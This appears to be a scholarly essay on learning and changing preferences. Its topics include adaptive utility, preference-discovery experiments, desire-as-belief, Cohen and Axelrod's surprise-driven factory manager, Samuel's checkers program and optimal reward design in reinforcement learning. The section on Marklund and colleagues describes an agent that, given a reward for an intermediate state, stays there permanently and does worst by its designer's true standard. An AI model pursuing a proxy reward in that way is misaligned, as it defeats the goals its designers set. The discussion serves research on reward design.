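A man who at breakfast wants to be a monk and at lunch wants to be a banker may not know which life he would like. His most basic wish, for a life he would like, could stay the same all day while his opinion about how to satisfy it changed. Bayes' rule already governs changes of opinion, so on this view it would also govern many changes of preference. This proposal extends Bayes' rule to preferences more directly than any other. It supposes that a person has fixed tastes, knows only some of them, and learns the rest from experience.

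### A utility one has to discover

Herbert Simon wrote in 1955 that an organism "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". Twenty years later, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot built a theory on this idea and called it adaptive utility. Houlding (2008) worked out the theory's foundations in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*.

The theory describes a person who is unsure which of several utility functions is hers. Let θ stand for her true tastes, which she cannot choose and which do not change. She has a degree of belief in each possible θ, and she values an option r at its average utility:

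U(r) = sum over θ of P(θ) × u(r | θ)

She then tries something and notices how much she enjoys it (experience x). If she has a view about how likely x would be under each θ, she can use Bayes' rule to update her probabilities for θ and then recalculate U. Her ranking of the options may reverse, although none of the functions u(r | θ) has changed.

Suppose Clara has never been to the opera. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she would love it, in which case an evening there is worth 10 to her, and a 0.7 chance that it is worth 0. An evening at home is worth 4. The opera has an expected utility of 3, so if she had only one free evening, she should stay at home. But suppose she has two free evenings, and one visit would tell her whether she loves the opera.

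| | First evening | Second evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home twice | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Try the opera, then choose | 3 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 | 8.8 |

The visit lowers her expected utility by 1 on the first evening and raises it by 1.8 on the second, because there is a 0.3 chance that she will then swap an evening worth 4 for one worth 10. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such early exploration as an investment whose return is information. The more evenings she has left, the smaller the chance of loving opera that justifies the visit. With one later evening, she must give herself more than a 0.25 chance. With ten, a 0.06 chance is enough.

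One visit rarely settles whether someone loves opera, since even opera lovers have some dull nights. Suppose that opera lovers enjoy 80 per cent of performances and everyone else enjoys 20 per cent, and that the values 10 and 0 are averages over many nights. If Clara enjoys her first visit, her confidence that she loves opera rises from 0.3 to about 0.63, and she should go again. If she doesn't, it falls to about 0.1, and she should stay at home. Before the first visit, her second evening is therefore worth about 4.9 on average, instead of the 5.8 it would be worth if one visit settled the question. The expected gain from one later evening no longer makes up for the expected loss on the first visit, but the gain from two would.

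Houlding points out that, for a single choice, the theory gives the same recommendation as ordinary decision theory would for someone whose tastes matched Clara's average. The theory makes a difference only when she can use what she learns. This would explain why people test-drive cars and companies hand out free samples, neither of which makes much sense if buyers already know how much they will like the product.

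Clara's change of mind about opera is a change in a derived preference. She wanted enjoyable evenings all along and has learned where to find them. So adaptive utility gives no rule for changing basic preferences. If the theory is right, basic preferences change less often than they seem to, and Bayes' rule covers more of the changes people notice.

### Comparing the tastes one might have

Clara's calculation depends on comparing how much she would gain from opera if she loved it with how much she would lose if she didn't. This comparison is harder to justify than it looks, because stretching or shifting a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents. If Clara doesn't love opera, she prefers staying home, and we can represent that preference with 4 for home and 0 for opera, or equally well with 4 and 3. But with 4 and 3, the opera has an average value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 ×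 3 = 5.1, which is more than 4, so she should go at once, even if she never has another free evening.

Houlding discusses a solution by Boutilier, who assumed that the same outcome is best, and the same outcome worst, whatever the person's tastes turn out to be. These two outcomes can then anchor the scale. The assumption fails for someone choosing between an apple and a banana who doesn't know which she prefers, because the best outcome depends on her tastes. Houlding would instead have her compare combinations of outcomes and tastes. For example, she could consider whether she would rather stay at home as someone who dislikes opera, or take a gamble between going to the opera as someone who loves it and going as someone who hates it.

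Nobody could play such a gamble, since people cannot choose their tastes. Evaluating it is rather like deciding whether one friend would enjoy a concert more than another would enjoy a film. People make such comparisons, but Bayes' rule does not help with them. Ruth did not have to make one when she learned about the restaurant, because she used the same utility function throughout.

### Do people discover their preferences?

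The economist Charles Plott made a related proposal about real behaviour in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have stable preferences but do not know them at first, so they choose inconsistently in unfamiliar situations and become more consistent with practice and feedback.

In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel (2024) show that some inconsistent choices can count against this hypothesis. In their models a person has a definite preference between two options only once she has tried both, so the order of her choices matters. If Clara picks opera over an evening at home on Monday and home over opera on Friday, she may have discovered that she dislikes opera. If she then picks opera again from the same pair, none of their simplest models fits her choices, because she had already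 tried both. The test is less strict if one visit leaves her unsure whether she likes opera, because she may go again to find out. Ferreira and Gravel call the evidence for the hypothesis mixed.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, studied how fully people discover their preferences when they have to spend money to learn them. They recruited 646 American participants online and gave them money to spend over 10 or 20 rounds on ten imaginary fruits and on bread. Bread was always available and worth 65 points a unit. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a rough estimate, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. Participants' points were converted into real money.

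Even with 20 rounds, only about half the participants tried every fruit. Most stopped exploring well before the end, and three quarters bought nothing new in the last five rounds. By then they were too pessimistic about the fruits they had never tried, by 15 points on average, because someone who overrates a fruit buys it and finds out, while someone who underrates it doesn't buy it and so doesn't learn otherwise. The losses were modest, since participants still earned about 95 per cent of the possible points in the last round. But their choices had largely settled even though they had not learned all their preferences. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) derives the general result that choices eventually become stable, but not necessarily at the person's true preferences.

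This experiment shows how people search when their tastes are fixed but they have yet to discover them. It can't show that people's real tastes are fixed, because the experimenters assigned the values. It also shows how easily error can be mistaken for learning. In 21 per cent of their choices, participants took an option they had already tried even though they knew another available option was worth more.

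Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by consuming in the lab*, used real music instead. In each of 50 rounds, participants chose one of four styles, listened to a one-minute sample and rated it out of ten. For 68 of them the styles were familiar ones such as pop and classical. The other 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Asia and Europe. The researchers assumed that each person has a fixed average liking for each style and revises her estimate of it after every sample:

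new estimate = old estimate + ρ × (latest experience − old estimate)

ρ is the weight she gives to the latest sample. If k is the variance of her beliefs about her average liking, and h is the variance in how much she likes individual pieces in that style, then ρ = k / (k + h). As she hears more, k shrinks and so does ρ. If k starts at 4 and h is 4, her estimate moves halfway towards her first experience, a third of the way towards her second and a quarter of the way towards her third.

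People behaved as though they were exploring. In the unfamiliar group, 61.5 per cent of choices were of a style other than the one the model predicted the person would enjoy most, compared with 44.7 per cent in the familiar group. Exploration also declined over the session, as one would expect if they were learning. Participants liked classical music and jazz more than their listening habits had suggested. But in the unfamiliar group, those who explored most in the early rounds enjoyed the session no more than those who explored least.

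By the end, people's estimated predictions were much closer to their estimated true tastes. This is weaker evidence for discovery than it seems, because the researchers calculated both from the same ratings and assumed that true tastes were fixed. Ratings also tended to fall as people heard more of a style. The model treats this as satiation, a temporary effect on top of a constant taste, but a critic could call it a change of taste.

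Studies of gambling raise similar doubts. Charness, Chemaya and Trujano-Ochoa, in *Learning your own risk preferences*, had people choose a lottery, roll dice for 24 unpaid practice rounds and choose again. People were less averse to risk the second time, as the researchers had predicted. They may have learned how they feel about risk, or they may only have got a better sense of the odds. Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, found a third possibility in seven experiments with 540 people. Participants took more risks when they were going to see the outcome of each choice. Those who knew this in advance did so from the first choice, before they had seen any outcome to learn from. The researchers attribute the effect to curiosity and fear of regret. The extra risk-taking did not bring people closer to choosing the gamble with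 the highest expected payoff.

*Constructing Stable Preferences* offers a rival explanation for why experienced people choose more consistently, which is that people often start with no settled preference and form one by choosing. A first-time buyer of a pushchair struggles to decide how much its weight matters compared with its other features, while an experienced buyer has already decided. Both theories predict that choices will settle down, but they differ about what would happen if we could push similar people into different early choices. Those people should end up with the same preferences if they are discovering them and go on trying things for long enough, but they might not if they are constructing them.

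*Does choice change preferences* comes close to such a test. It reports a large online study in which researchers effectively randomised people's first choices between monetary lotteries and found no effect on their later preferences. The earlier finding was that people rate a holiday destination more highly after they think they have chosen it. The results may differ because a lottery has little in it besides amounts of money and their probabilities, which leaves a person less room to build a new preference than a holiday does.

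### Believing that something is good

Clara learns that she enjoys opera, which is a fact about herself. On the Desire-as-Belief thesis, a person instead learns that something is good, and her desire changes to match. David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that the thesis conflicts with Bayesian updating. Bradley and List restate his argument and reply to it in *Desire-as-belief revisited* (2009).

Let p be any proposition, such as "the town will build a theatre", and let p° be the proposition that p is desirable. The thesis is that for every p,

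U(p) = P(p°)

Lewis's second premise is invariance. How much a person desires p should not change merely because she learns that p is true. If a subscript p marks her attitudes after learning p, then

U_p(p) = U(p)

The third premise is that she conditionalizes, so that P_p(p°) = P(p° | p). If the thesis holds both before and after she learns p, it follows that

P(p° | p) = U_p(p) = U(p) = P(p°)

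So her confidence that a theatre would be desirable must not depend on whether the town builds one. That may be true now, but the premises require it to stay true whatever she learns. Suppose she is 50 per cent confident that the town will build a theatre and 50 per cent confident that a theatre would be desirable, and treats the two propositions as independent, so that each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. Then she learns only that the two propositions are not both true. The three remaining combinations now have probability 1/3 each. Her confidence that a theatre would be desirable is 1/3, but on the supposition that the town builds one it is 0. If she then learns that the town is building it, her desire for it has to fall from 1/3 to 0, which violates invariance.

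Bradley and List reply that Lewis's troublesome evidence mixes facts with values. They describe each possible world as a pair of all the facts and all the truths about what is good. Suppose a person's beliefs about the two are independent, so that the probability of any pair is the probability of its facts times the probability of its values. Then no purely factual discovery will change her beliefs about value. If p is purely factual and p° purely evaluative, the thesis and invariance both hold, and they still hold as she learns more facts.

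Bradley and List see no reason to accept invariance when a person's beliefs about facts and values are connected. For example, someone who thinks the town would build a theatre only if it were a bad idea should want the theatre less when she hears that it is going ahead. Bradley and List therefore conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only when one of its premises is implausible.

This is a good answer to Lewis, but in the case where everything fits together, no fact counts as evidence about value, so that case is of little use to anyone who hopes to learn from experience what is good. If Clara takes her delight at the opera as evidence that opera is good, she must be willing to give up invariance, which she can do without contradiction. The reply also does not answer other objections, including the one in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* against versions of the thesis with only two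 levels of goodness.

### Desires that carry a forecast

Peter Railton argues that experience can correct desires without turning them into beliefs about value. His chapter in Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017) treats learning as part of what desire is. On his view, when someone wants a thing, she finds the idea of it attractive, and this attraction comes with an expectation of what having it will be like. Her desire grows stronger if the experience is better than she expected and weakens if it is worse. She need not form an opinion about what is good, and may hardly notice that she is learning.

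The rule has the same form as the one in the music experiment. If Clara expects the opera to be worth 3, finds it worth 10 and gives the experience a weight of one half, the strength of her desire rises to 6.5. Railton's view also complicates the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires, because a desire that includes a forecast can be wrong in roughly the way a belief can.

But this kind of correction suits some desires better than others. A woman who wants to know whether her husband is unfaithful may find the truth far more painful than she expected and still be glad she asked. The pain does not show that she was wrong to want to know. Someone who wants her grandchildren to flourish after her death will not experience whether they do. In both cases the person wants something other than an experience of her own, so the gap between expected and actual experience is poor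 evidence about whether she should want it.

### Tastes that change while one is learning them

Adaptive utility works well for Clara because her liking for opera existed before she went. With an acquired taste, it is less clear that there was anything to discover. Suppose a woman gets 5 units of utility from a glass of juice, 2 from each of her first twenty beers and 8 from every beer after that. If she assumed her liking for beer was fixed, each early beer would make her more certain that she disliked it, and she would stop long before the twenty-first.

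A defender can say that the drinker's fixed taste is the whole pattern, 2 at first and 8 later. She could then plan on each of the first twenty beers being worth 3 less to her than juice, 60 in total, and on the next twenty making up for it. The mathematics still works, but the defender has given up the idea that she liked beer all along without knowing it. On day one she prefers juice, and she is right to. Her ranking later reverses because drinking has changed her, and the same kind of pattern could describe a liking produced by a drug.

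Perhaps she gained a skill, as Stigler and Becker would suggest. The Hong Kong university HKUST (2015) describes studies in which people reported their experience with beer and then took a blind taste test. Those who had tried a wider range of brands and types were better at identifying high-quality beers, though people with sharper palates may also have been more inclined to try many beers. But noticing more about a drink doesn't mean liking it more, since a skilled taster also notices more of what is wrong with a bad beer.

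Religious conversion fits the model even less well. Suppose a banker becomes a monk. If he wanted a fulfilling life all along, he may have learned that prayer fulfils him. Yet he may sincerely deny that he prays for the sake of fulfilment, and refuse a pill that would give him the same feeling without God. The Desire-as-Belief thesis fits this case better, since he would say that he has come to see that serving God is good. But his standards of evidence may have changed as well. Before his conversion, he would have attributed a feeling of awe in church to the music, whereas now he takes it as a sign of God. If he had only conditionalized on the awe, he would have kept his old view of what awe indicates and still attributed it to the music.

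In other cases tastes drift. A Bayesian can allow for this by adding uncertainty about θ between one experience and the next. Suppose that k and h are both 4, as before, and that drift adds 2 to the variance each time. The weight on the latest experience then stays at 1/2, whereas with fixed tastes it would fall to 1/11 by the tenth experience. So someone needs an opinion about how fast her tastes drift before she can learn what they are. She will be slow to notice a change if she wrongly believes that they are fixed, and will give too much weight to one bad evening if she wrongly believes that they drift.

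Her ratings may help her form one. If her taste is fixed, her enjoyment should vary around a constant level while her predictions approach that level. If her taste is drifting, her enjoyment should show a trend. But the scale she rates on can also change. In the model in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022), people can make only a limited number of fine distinctions, so their utility adapts to the range of rewards they usually get. A diner who becomes rich might give a 5 to a meal she once called an 8, and still prefer it to all the same meals. In Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod's 1984 model, surprise changes the utility function itself, so the person is no longer estimating something fixed.

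### What makes an enjoyable evening evidence?

Clara needs some basis for her starting guess of 0.3. She might ask friends with similar tastes, or think about how much she enjoys musicals. Delaney and colleagues gave their participants a starting guess, and Lévy-Garboua and colleagues inferred one from how often people said they listened to each style.

Every Bayesian starts from a prior probability, but a bad prior can do more lasting harm when the question is what one likes. Two people who disagree about ravens can watch the same birds and will often come to agree. But suppose two women would both love opera, and one gives this a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.2. If each could go again on one later evening, only the first will go. The second stays at home, gets no evidence, and never learns that she would love it. Someone who started with a probability of zero would not be persuaded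 even by a wonderful evening. And if an experience is unlike anything a person can imagine beforehand, she may have no sensible way to choose a prior at all.

Clara also has to decide what her enjoyment is evidence of. If she always goes to the opera with her closest friend, she may be enjoying the company. She can check this by going alone, or by seeing her friend somewhere else. If she enjoys opera only after two glasses of wine, she can treat "opera with wine" and "opera without wine" as separate options and learn the value of each, without asking which reveals her true taste.

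That will not work if a hypnotist has made Clara love opera for good. Each visit will now be worth 10 to her, as it would be to someone who had always loved opera. If θ stands for whatever predicts her future enjoyment, her delight is excellent evidence about θ and she should keep going. But her delight is no evidence about θ if it stands for the tastes she had before the hypnosis. Clara could apply Bayes' rule correctly on either reading, and would have to decide on other grounds which one she means by "what I truly like".

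## Can surprise guide a change in what one values?

When Clara enjoys the opera more than she expected, under adaptive utility she revises her estimate of her tastes, which have not changed. The social scientists Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod proposed in *Coping with Complexity* (1984) that surprise should sometimes change the tastes themselves. People have to act on an incomplete picture of the world, and someone whose picture is wrong may get better results by coming to value different things. Cohen and Axelrod argued for this with a small model of a factory.

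### A manager who never finds out that she is wrong

A manager has a fixed number of labour hours to divide between production and maintenance. If x is the amount she gives to production, she believes that output is

y = −x² + bx

so that extra production labour helps at first and then does harm, because the machines need maintenance too. She doesn't know b. After each period she works out which b would explain the output she got, which is y/x + x, and next time she chooses the x that would be best if this estimate were right. That is half the estimate.

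In fact the factory also loses a constant amount to pilferage, which she knows nothing about:

y = −x² + bx + c, where c is negative

The loss is the same whatever she does, so it should not affect her choice. Suppose b is 10 and c is −12. Her best choice is x = 5, which gives an output of 13. But she blames the missing output on b, so she estimates b as 10 − 12/x, which is too low, and cuts production labour. The loss is then spread over fewer hours, so her estimate drops further and she cuts again. If she starts with x above 2, she eventually settles at x = 3, where output is 9. Her estimate of b is then 6, and her equation predicts −9 + 18 = 9, which matches her actual output.

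This is a misspecification trap. A model is misspecified when it has the wrong form, so that no value of b would make it true. The manager's results now match her mistaken belief exactly, so she has no reason to doubt it. She thinks that x = 5 would produce only 5, when it would produce 13. Even if she tried it once and the surprising 13 raised her estimate to 7.6, she would choose 3.8 next and drift back to 3.

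### Valuing the work itself

Cohen and Axelrod let the manager care about production labour for its own sake as well as for its output. Her utility becomes

U = y + wx

where w is the value she puts on each unit of production labour. She now chooses x = (estimate of b + w) / 2, so a higher w makes her put more labour into production. Surprise, D, is the utility she experiences minus the utility she expected. After each period she changes w by the rule

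new w = old w + [(x − previous x) / |x|] × (D / x)

If she cut production labour and was disappointed, w rises. It also rises if she added labour and was pleasantly surprised. It falls in the other two cases.

The table compares two managers who start at x = 10 with w = 0. One keeps w at 0, and the other uses the rule from period 1 on.

| Period | x, fixed w | Output, fixed w | w | x, changing w | Expected output | Actual output |
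|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −12 | 0 | 10 | – | −12 |
| 1 | 4.40 | 12.64 | 0 | 4.40 | 19.36 | 12.64 |
| 2 | 3.64 | 11.14 | 1.94 | 4.61 | 12.28 | 12.85 |
| 3 | 3.35 | 10.28 | 1.95 | 4.67 | 12.73 | 12.89 |
| Eventually | 3 | 9 | 1.95 | 4.70 | 12.91 | 12.91 |

In period 1 both managers have cut labour by 5.6 and both get 6.72 less than they expected. The first concludes only that labour is less productive than she thought. The second concludes this too, but w also rises by (−5.6 / 4.4) × (−6.72 / 4.4), or about 1.94, which nearly cancels the effect of her mistake. She ends close to the best possible result, even though she still believes in the wrong equation and it still predicts her output perfectly at the end.

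The rule works because the surprise, D, is the difference between how much output really changed when the manager changed x and how much she thought it would. The value of w is the same in expected and experienced utility, so it cancels, and D depends only on output. Her estimate of b always fits the previous period exactly, so D reflects only her error in predicting the change. If output fell by more than she predicted when she cut labour, an extra hour of labour is worth more than she believes. The rule then raises w without requiring her to work out why.

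This also means the rule isn't limited to pilferage. If the factory had an unnoticed gain of 12 instead of a loss, a manager with fixed w would put too much labour into production and settle at x = 6. The rule would make w negative and bring her closer to x = 5. Cohen and Axelrod tested three kinds of mistaken belief besides the missing loss.

### How much it helps, and when it does harm

Cohen and Axelrod compared the two managers for a wide range of losses and starting allocations. The one who changed her values usually produced more, in some cases about twice as much. No manager could produce more than twice as much as a manager with fixed w who settles at a resting point. With b = 10, the manager with fixed w has a resting point only if the loss is 12.5 or less. At a loss of 12.5, she rests at x = 2.5 and produces 6.25, half the best possible output of 12.5.

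The benefit depends heavily on where the manager starts, because w changes only while x is changing. If she starts at x = 5 in the example, her first cut and her disappointment are both small, so w rises to only about 0.26 and she ends with an output of 10.2. If she starts at x = 3 with an estimate of 6, nothing surprises her and w stays at 0. The rule can therefore keep a manager from falling all the way into the trap but can't get her out once she has settled there.

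It can also make things much worse. Cohen and Axelrod chose an equation that gives surprise a large role without letting the manager's values grow out of control. Dividing by x slows changes in w. If the rule only multiplied the change in x by the surprise, w would jump to about 38 after period 1, the manager would choose x = 22, and output would fall to about −290. The next change in w would be larger still. But dividing by x slows w less when x is small. A manager who starts at x = 1.6 cuts production labour almost to nothing, gets some very large surprises, and ends up with w at about 44. She then puts nearly 27 units of labour into production and loses about 460 units of output per period.

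Bad luck would mislead her too. Suppose she adds labour in the same week that a storm floods the warehouse. Her output is disappointing, so w falls, although the storm had nothing to do with how she divided the labour. The model contains no chance events. A rule that treats every surprise as a sign that one's values should change would need some protection against such events.

### Better by which standard?

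A change in values can easily look good if one judges it by the new values. The manager with w at 44 gets 44 units of utility from every unit of production labour, so she does very well by her new utility function. But judging only by the old utility function assumes that the old values were right. Cohen and Axelrod therefore asked whether the result was better by both functions.

| Where the manager ends up | Old utility (y) | New utility (y + wx) | Fixed-w manager's result, by the new utility |
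|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 10, w becomes 1.95 | 12.9 | 22.1 | 14.9 |
| Starts at 1.6, w becomes about 44 | −462 | 718 | 141 |

The first change passes because a manager at x = 3 gets only 9 by the old utility. The second fails because it is far better by the new utility but far worse by the old one.

If a person can tell which option is best, few changes in her basic preferences should pass this test, since her old wants nearly always come out best by their own standard. The manager can't tell, so a change could leave her better off by her old standard. But she couldn't have chosen the change on those grounds, because at x = 3 she expects more production labour to reduce output and would turn down an offer to raise w.

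Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2024) describes the model as combining a descriptive claim, that surprise causes people's preferences to change, with a normative claim, that a person whose preferences change in this way does better than one whose preferences stay fixed. The factory example supports only the normative claim, and only for people who are mistaken in a suitable way. Psychologists have studied how people mispredict their own utility, but a person who does so could change her forecasts without changing her values.

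### Is w only a rule of thumb?

The main objection is that the manager's real goal never changes. She wants output, and w is a correction that happens to get her more of it, much as setting a watch five minutes fast helps someone catch trains. If so, Cohen and Axelrod have modeled a clever habit rather than a change in basic preferences.

They treat w as part of the manager's utility, and her behaviour supports this. Once she has settled at x = 4.7, she estimates b at about 7.45. By her own equation, cutting production labour to about 3.7 would raise output from 12.9 to nearly 13.9. She doesn't cut it, because she would rather have the extra production labour. Someone who sets her watch fast believes that this helps her catch trains, whereas the manager believes that her attachment to production labour lowers output by almost one unit, so she can't be using that attachment as a means to output.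 Her preference for production labour is therefore basic, even though disappointment about output caused it.

The objection is harder to answer if we ask what the manager would do if she discovered the pilferage. If w were only a rule of thumb, she would drop it and choose x = 5. If she had come to value production labour, she would keep w at 1.95, choose about 6, and accept an output of about 12 instead of 13, a worse result by her old utility. The manager in the model never discovers the loss, so the model doesn't determine which she would do. We can therefore read w either way, but the rule for updating it is a rule for changing basic preferences only on the second reading.

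She could also correct her beliefs instead of changing w. If she remembered that x = 3 gave 9 and x = 5 gave 13, she could work out that no single b fits both results and that a constant loss of 12 would explain them. This would be better than changing w, since it would take her to exactly 5. But she would have to suspect a constant loss, and a real manager could suspect many other things. The surprise rule is attractive because she can use it without any idea of what she has left out.

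The rule comes closer to specifying which experiences justify a new basic preference than the models of Bradley and Hansson, which take the first change as given. A hypnotist could do even better by setting w at 2.4, which would bring the manager to exactly 5, but he would have to know about the pilferage. Surprise at least contains information about which way her values should move. But the change is justified by the extra output it produces. A woman who learns to enjoy swimming because it is good for her health has the same kind of reason, except that the manager can't see hers.

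### Learning to value a position in checkers

The idea of using surprise to correct an evaluation predates Cohen and Axelrod's model. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a program that learned to play checkers on an IBM computer. Exploring every line of play would have taken 10²¹ centuries even at three billion moves a second, so the program looked only a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position. The score was a weighted sum of the difference in pieces and sixteen other features of the board, which the program drew from a list of 38.

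The program learned the weights of these other features by comparing two scores for a position, one from the features alone and one that it calculated later by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the position had been better than it seemed, so the program gave more weight to features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. After eight or ten hours of play, a program of this kind could play better than the person who wrote it.

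Samuel had trouble with instability, just as one would expect from the factory. During the first 28 games at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and learning was erratic. Weak opponents also fooled the program, because their mistakes made its positions look better than they were. And because it ignored small deltas, it tended to credit a spectacular move to the position just before it, and not to the earlier positions that had made the move possible. Samuel made the program respond less to pleasant surprises than to unpleasant ones, introduce new features more slowly, and measure delta over a longer run of moves until it was large enough to count. Learning then became much steadier, though perhaps slower at first. (The later *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* replaced the weighted sum with a more elaborate method, which improved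 the program's play but still left it unable to outplay masters.)

Samuel kept one weight fixed, the program's preference for having more pieces than its opponent, because it helped to define the program's task. With the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. So learning could change which positions the program sought, but not whether it was trying to win. A program able to look ahead to the end of the game would have needed none of the other features, since it could have checked who won.

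### Rewards for a limited learner

Computer scientists later generalized this point in reinforcement learning, in which an agent (here a program acting in some environment) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a reward function assigns to each situation. Designers usually reward the agent for exactly what they want. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked whether a different reward function might produce better results by the designer's own standard. They called that standard fitness because they were also interested in how evolution gave animals their likes and dislikes.

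In one of their experiments, simulated agents lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, about 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the reward for quenching thirst was too large, agents did not eat often enough. An agent rewarded only for food could in principle have learned to drink in order to eat, but it did better if it disliked thirst from the start.

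In a second experiment, food was in boxes, and in one version no food appeared during the first half of an agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes anyway. Agents with this reward function spent their early lives opening boxes for no immediate benefit, which an observer would probably have called play. When the food arrived, they could feed themselves at once.

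Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, separated the two standards explicitly. The designer has one reward function, which measures how well the agent does, and gives the agent another to guide it. The problem is to find

R* = the R with the highest expected value of (designer's total reward when R guides the agent)

The best R can even reverse the designer's ranking. In one example, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. Fishing takes much longer to learn. The best reward function depends on how long the agent has:

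| Steps available | Best reward for the agent |
|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive for worms, zero for fish |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive for worms, strongly negative for fish |
| 26,000 or more | Strongly positive for fish, strongly negative for worms |

With a middling number of steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, so the designer's best choice is to make it dislike fish, even though the designer values fish more than the other food. When agents were given the best preferences that kept the designer's own ranking of the foods, they took up fishing only when they had about 40,000 steps.

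Sorg also found that only limited agents can benefit from wanting something other than what the designer wants, because an agent that is already as good as possible at getting what the designer wants has nothing to gain. Limited agents include those that can't look far ahead, have too little time to learn, or rely on a faulty model of their surroundings. The factory manager's model is faulty, and she would have no use for w if she knew about the pilferage. For agents with faulty models, Sorg found that it can help to penalise visits to places they predict badly, which works rather like anxiety. He cites a similar suggestion by Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) that evolution made people afraid of snakes in general because people are poor at telling which ones are dangerous, and finding out can be fatal.

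In these experiments the researchers found good rewards by trying thousands of candidates over many simulated lives, which no person can do. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh 2010) came closer to Cohen and Axelrod's rule. Its method gradually adjusts an agent's reward during its lifetime, in the direction that seems to improve its results. This approach also covers much of what Samuel did. According to *Optimal Rewards Versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg et al. 2011), for many planning agents any way of scoring the positions at the end of a search has an equivalent reward function, but some reward functions have no equivalent scoring.

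### When valuing the means goes wrong

It doesn't follow that valuing a means for its own sake is generally harmless. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent waits a long time in an ordinary state worth nothing, passes through an unpleasant one worth −1, and reaches a goal worth a large amount, after which the wait begins again. The agent can also choose to stay in the unpleasant state.

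Suppose the goal is worth 100, the unpleasant state is worth −1, and a full cycle takes 100 steps on average, with one step in each of these two states. The cycle is then worth (100 − 1) / 100 = 0.99 per step. Now suppose the agent instead gets a reward of 5 for being in the unpleasant state, because that state leads to the goal. The cycle now earns it (100 + 5) / 100 = 1.05 per step, but staying in the unpleasant state earns it 5 per step. So it stays there permanently and gets −1 per step by the true standard, which is the worst possible result.

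Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends can have this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. This doesn't contradict Sorg, because Marklund's agent maximises whatever reward it has perfectly, so changing that reward could only make it do worse. Small changes also matter less in the manager's case, because a small increase in w moves x by a small amount, whereas a small reward for the unpleasant state can change the agent's behaviour completely.

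Researchers still work on choosing rewards for limited learners. *RDA* (2026) builds on Singh and colleagues' formulation but replaces fitness with an instruction, and looks for the reward function that will lead an agent to learn the behaviour the instruction describes. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) have nearly the opposite aim, since they want the reward function itself to match a person's ranking of outcomes. In both, the person's standard stays fixed while the designer chooses a reward to serve it. The objection to Cohen and Axelrod is therefore much stronger here, because the designer can treat the agent's values as a tool.

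*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) simulates evolution without a designer who chooses among the agents. The agents inherit their parents' reward functions with small mutations, learn during their lives to get more of what they find rewarding, and die of hunger or old age. Rewards that help agents survive and reproduce become more common. Each agent's basic likes and dislikes stay fixed from birth, so the change in values happens across the population, through deaths instead of surprises.

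## Can reasons or experience justify new basic preferences?

Cohen and Axelrod's factory manager came to value production labour for its own sake. If she was right to, it was only because doing so increased output, which she already wanted. A warrant rule would also have to cover changes that serve nothing a person wanted before. When a banker becomes a monk, or a student who found symphonies dull comes to love them, we should be able to use the rule to judge whether the experience behind the change justified it. Followers of David Hume think no such rule is possible. Other philosophers have looked for something that could support a basic preference the way evidence supports a belief.

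### Hume's denial

In *Of the influencing motives of the will* (1739), Hume argued that a passion, which for him included any desire, cannot conflict with the truth because, unlike a belief, it represents nothing. A man's anger is no more a copy of something else than his height is. Hume allowed that we call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not achieve her end. Even then, he thought, the fault is in her judgment. In all other cases, he held that her desire is not contrary to reason, even if she would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch her finger.

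A warrant rule would therefore have no content. Suppose one diner comes to prefer Chinese food after tasting it, and another comes to prefer it under hypnosis. If both have consistent preferences and no relevant false beliefs, a Humean cannot call one change more reasonable than the other. She can still object to the hypnosis, but only because the diner or someone else minds it.

Some philosophers have tried to find further grounds for criticising a person's preferences in that person's other preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking. We can criticise his preference for smoking because it conflicts with this second-order preference, a preference about what to prefer. Hume's followers can accept this criticism because the conflict is a kind of inconsistency. But they would have no grounds for criticising an addict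 who is glad to be addicted.

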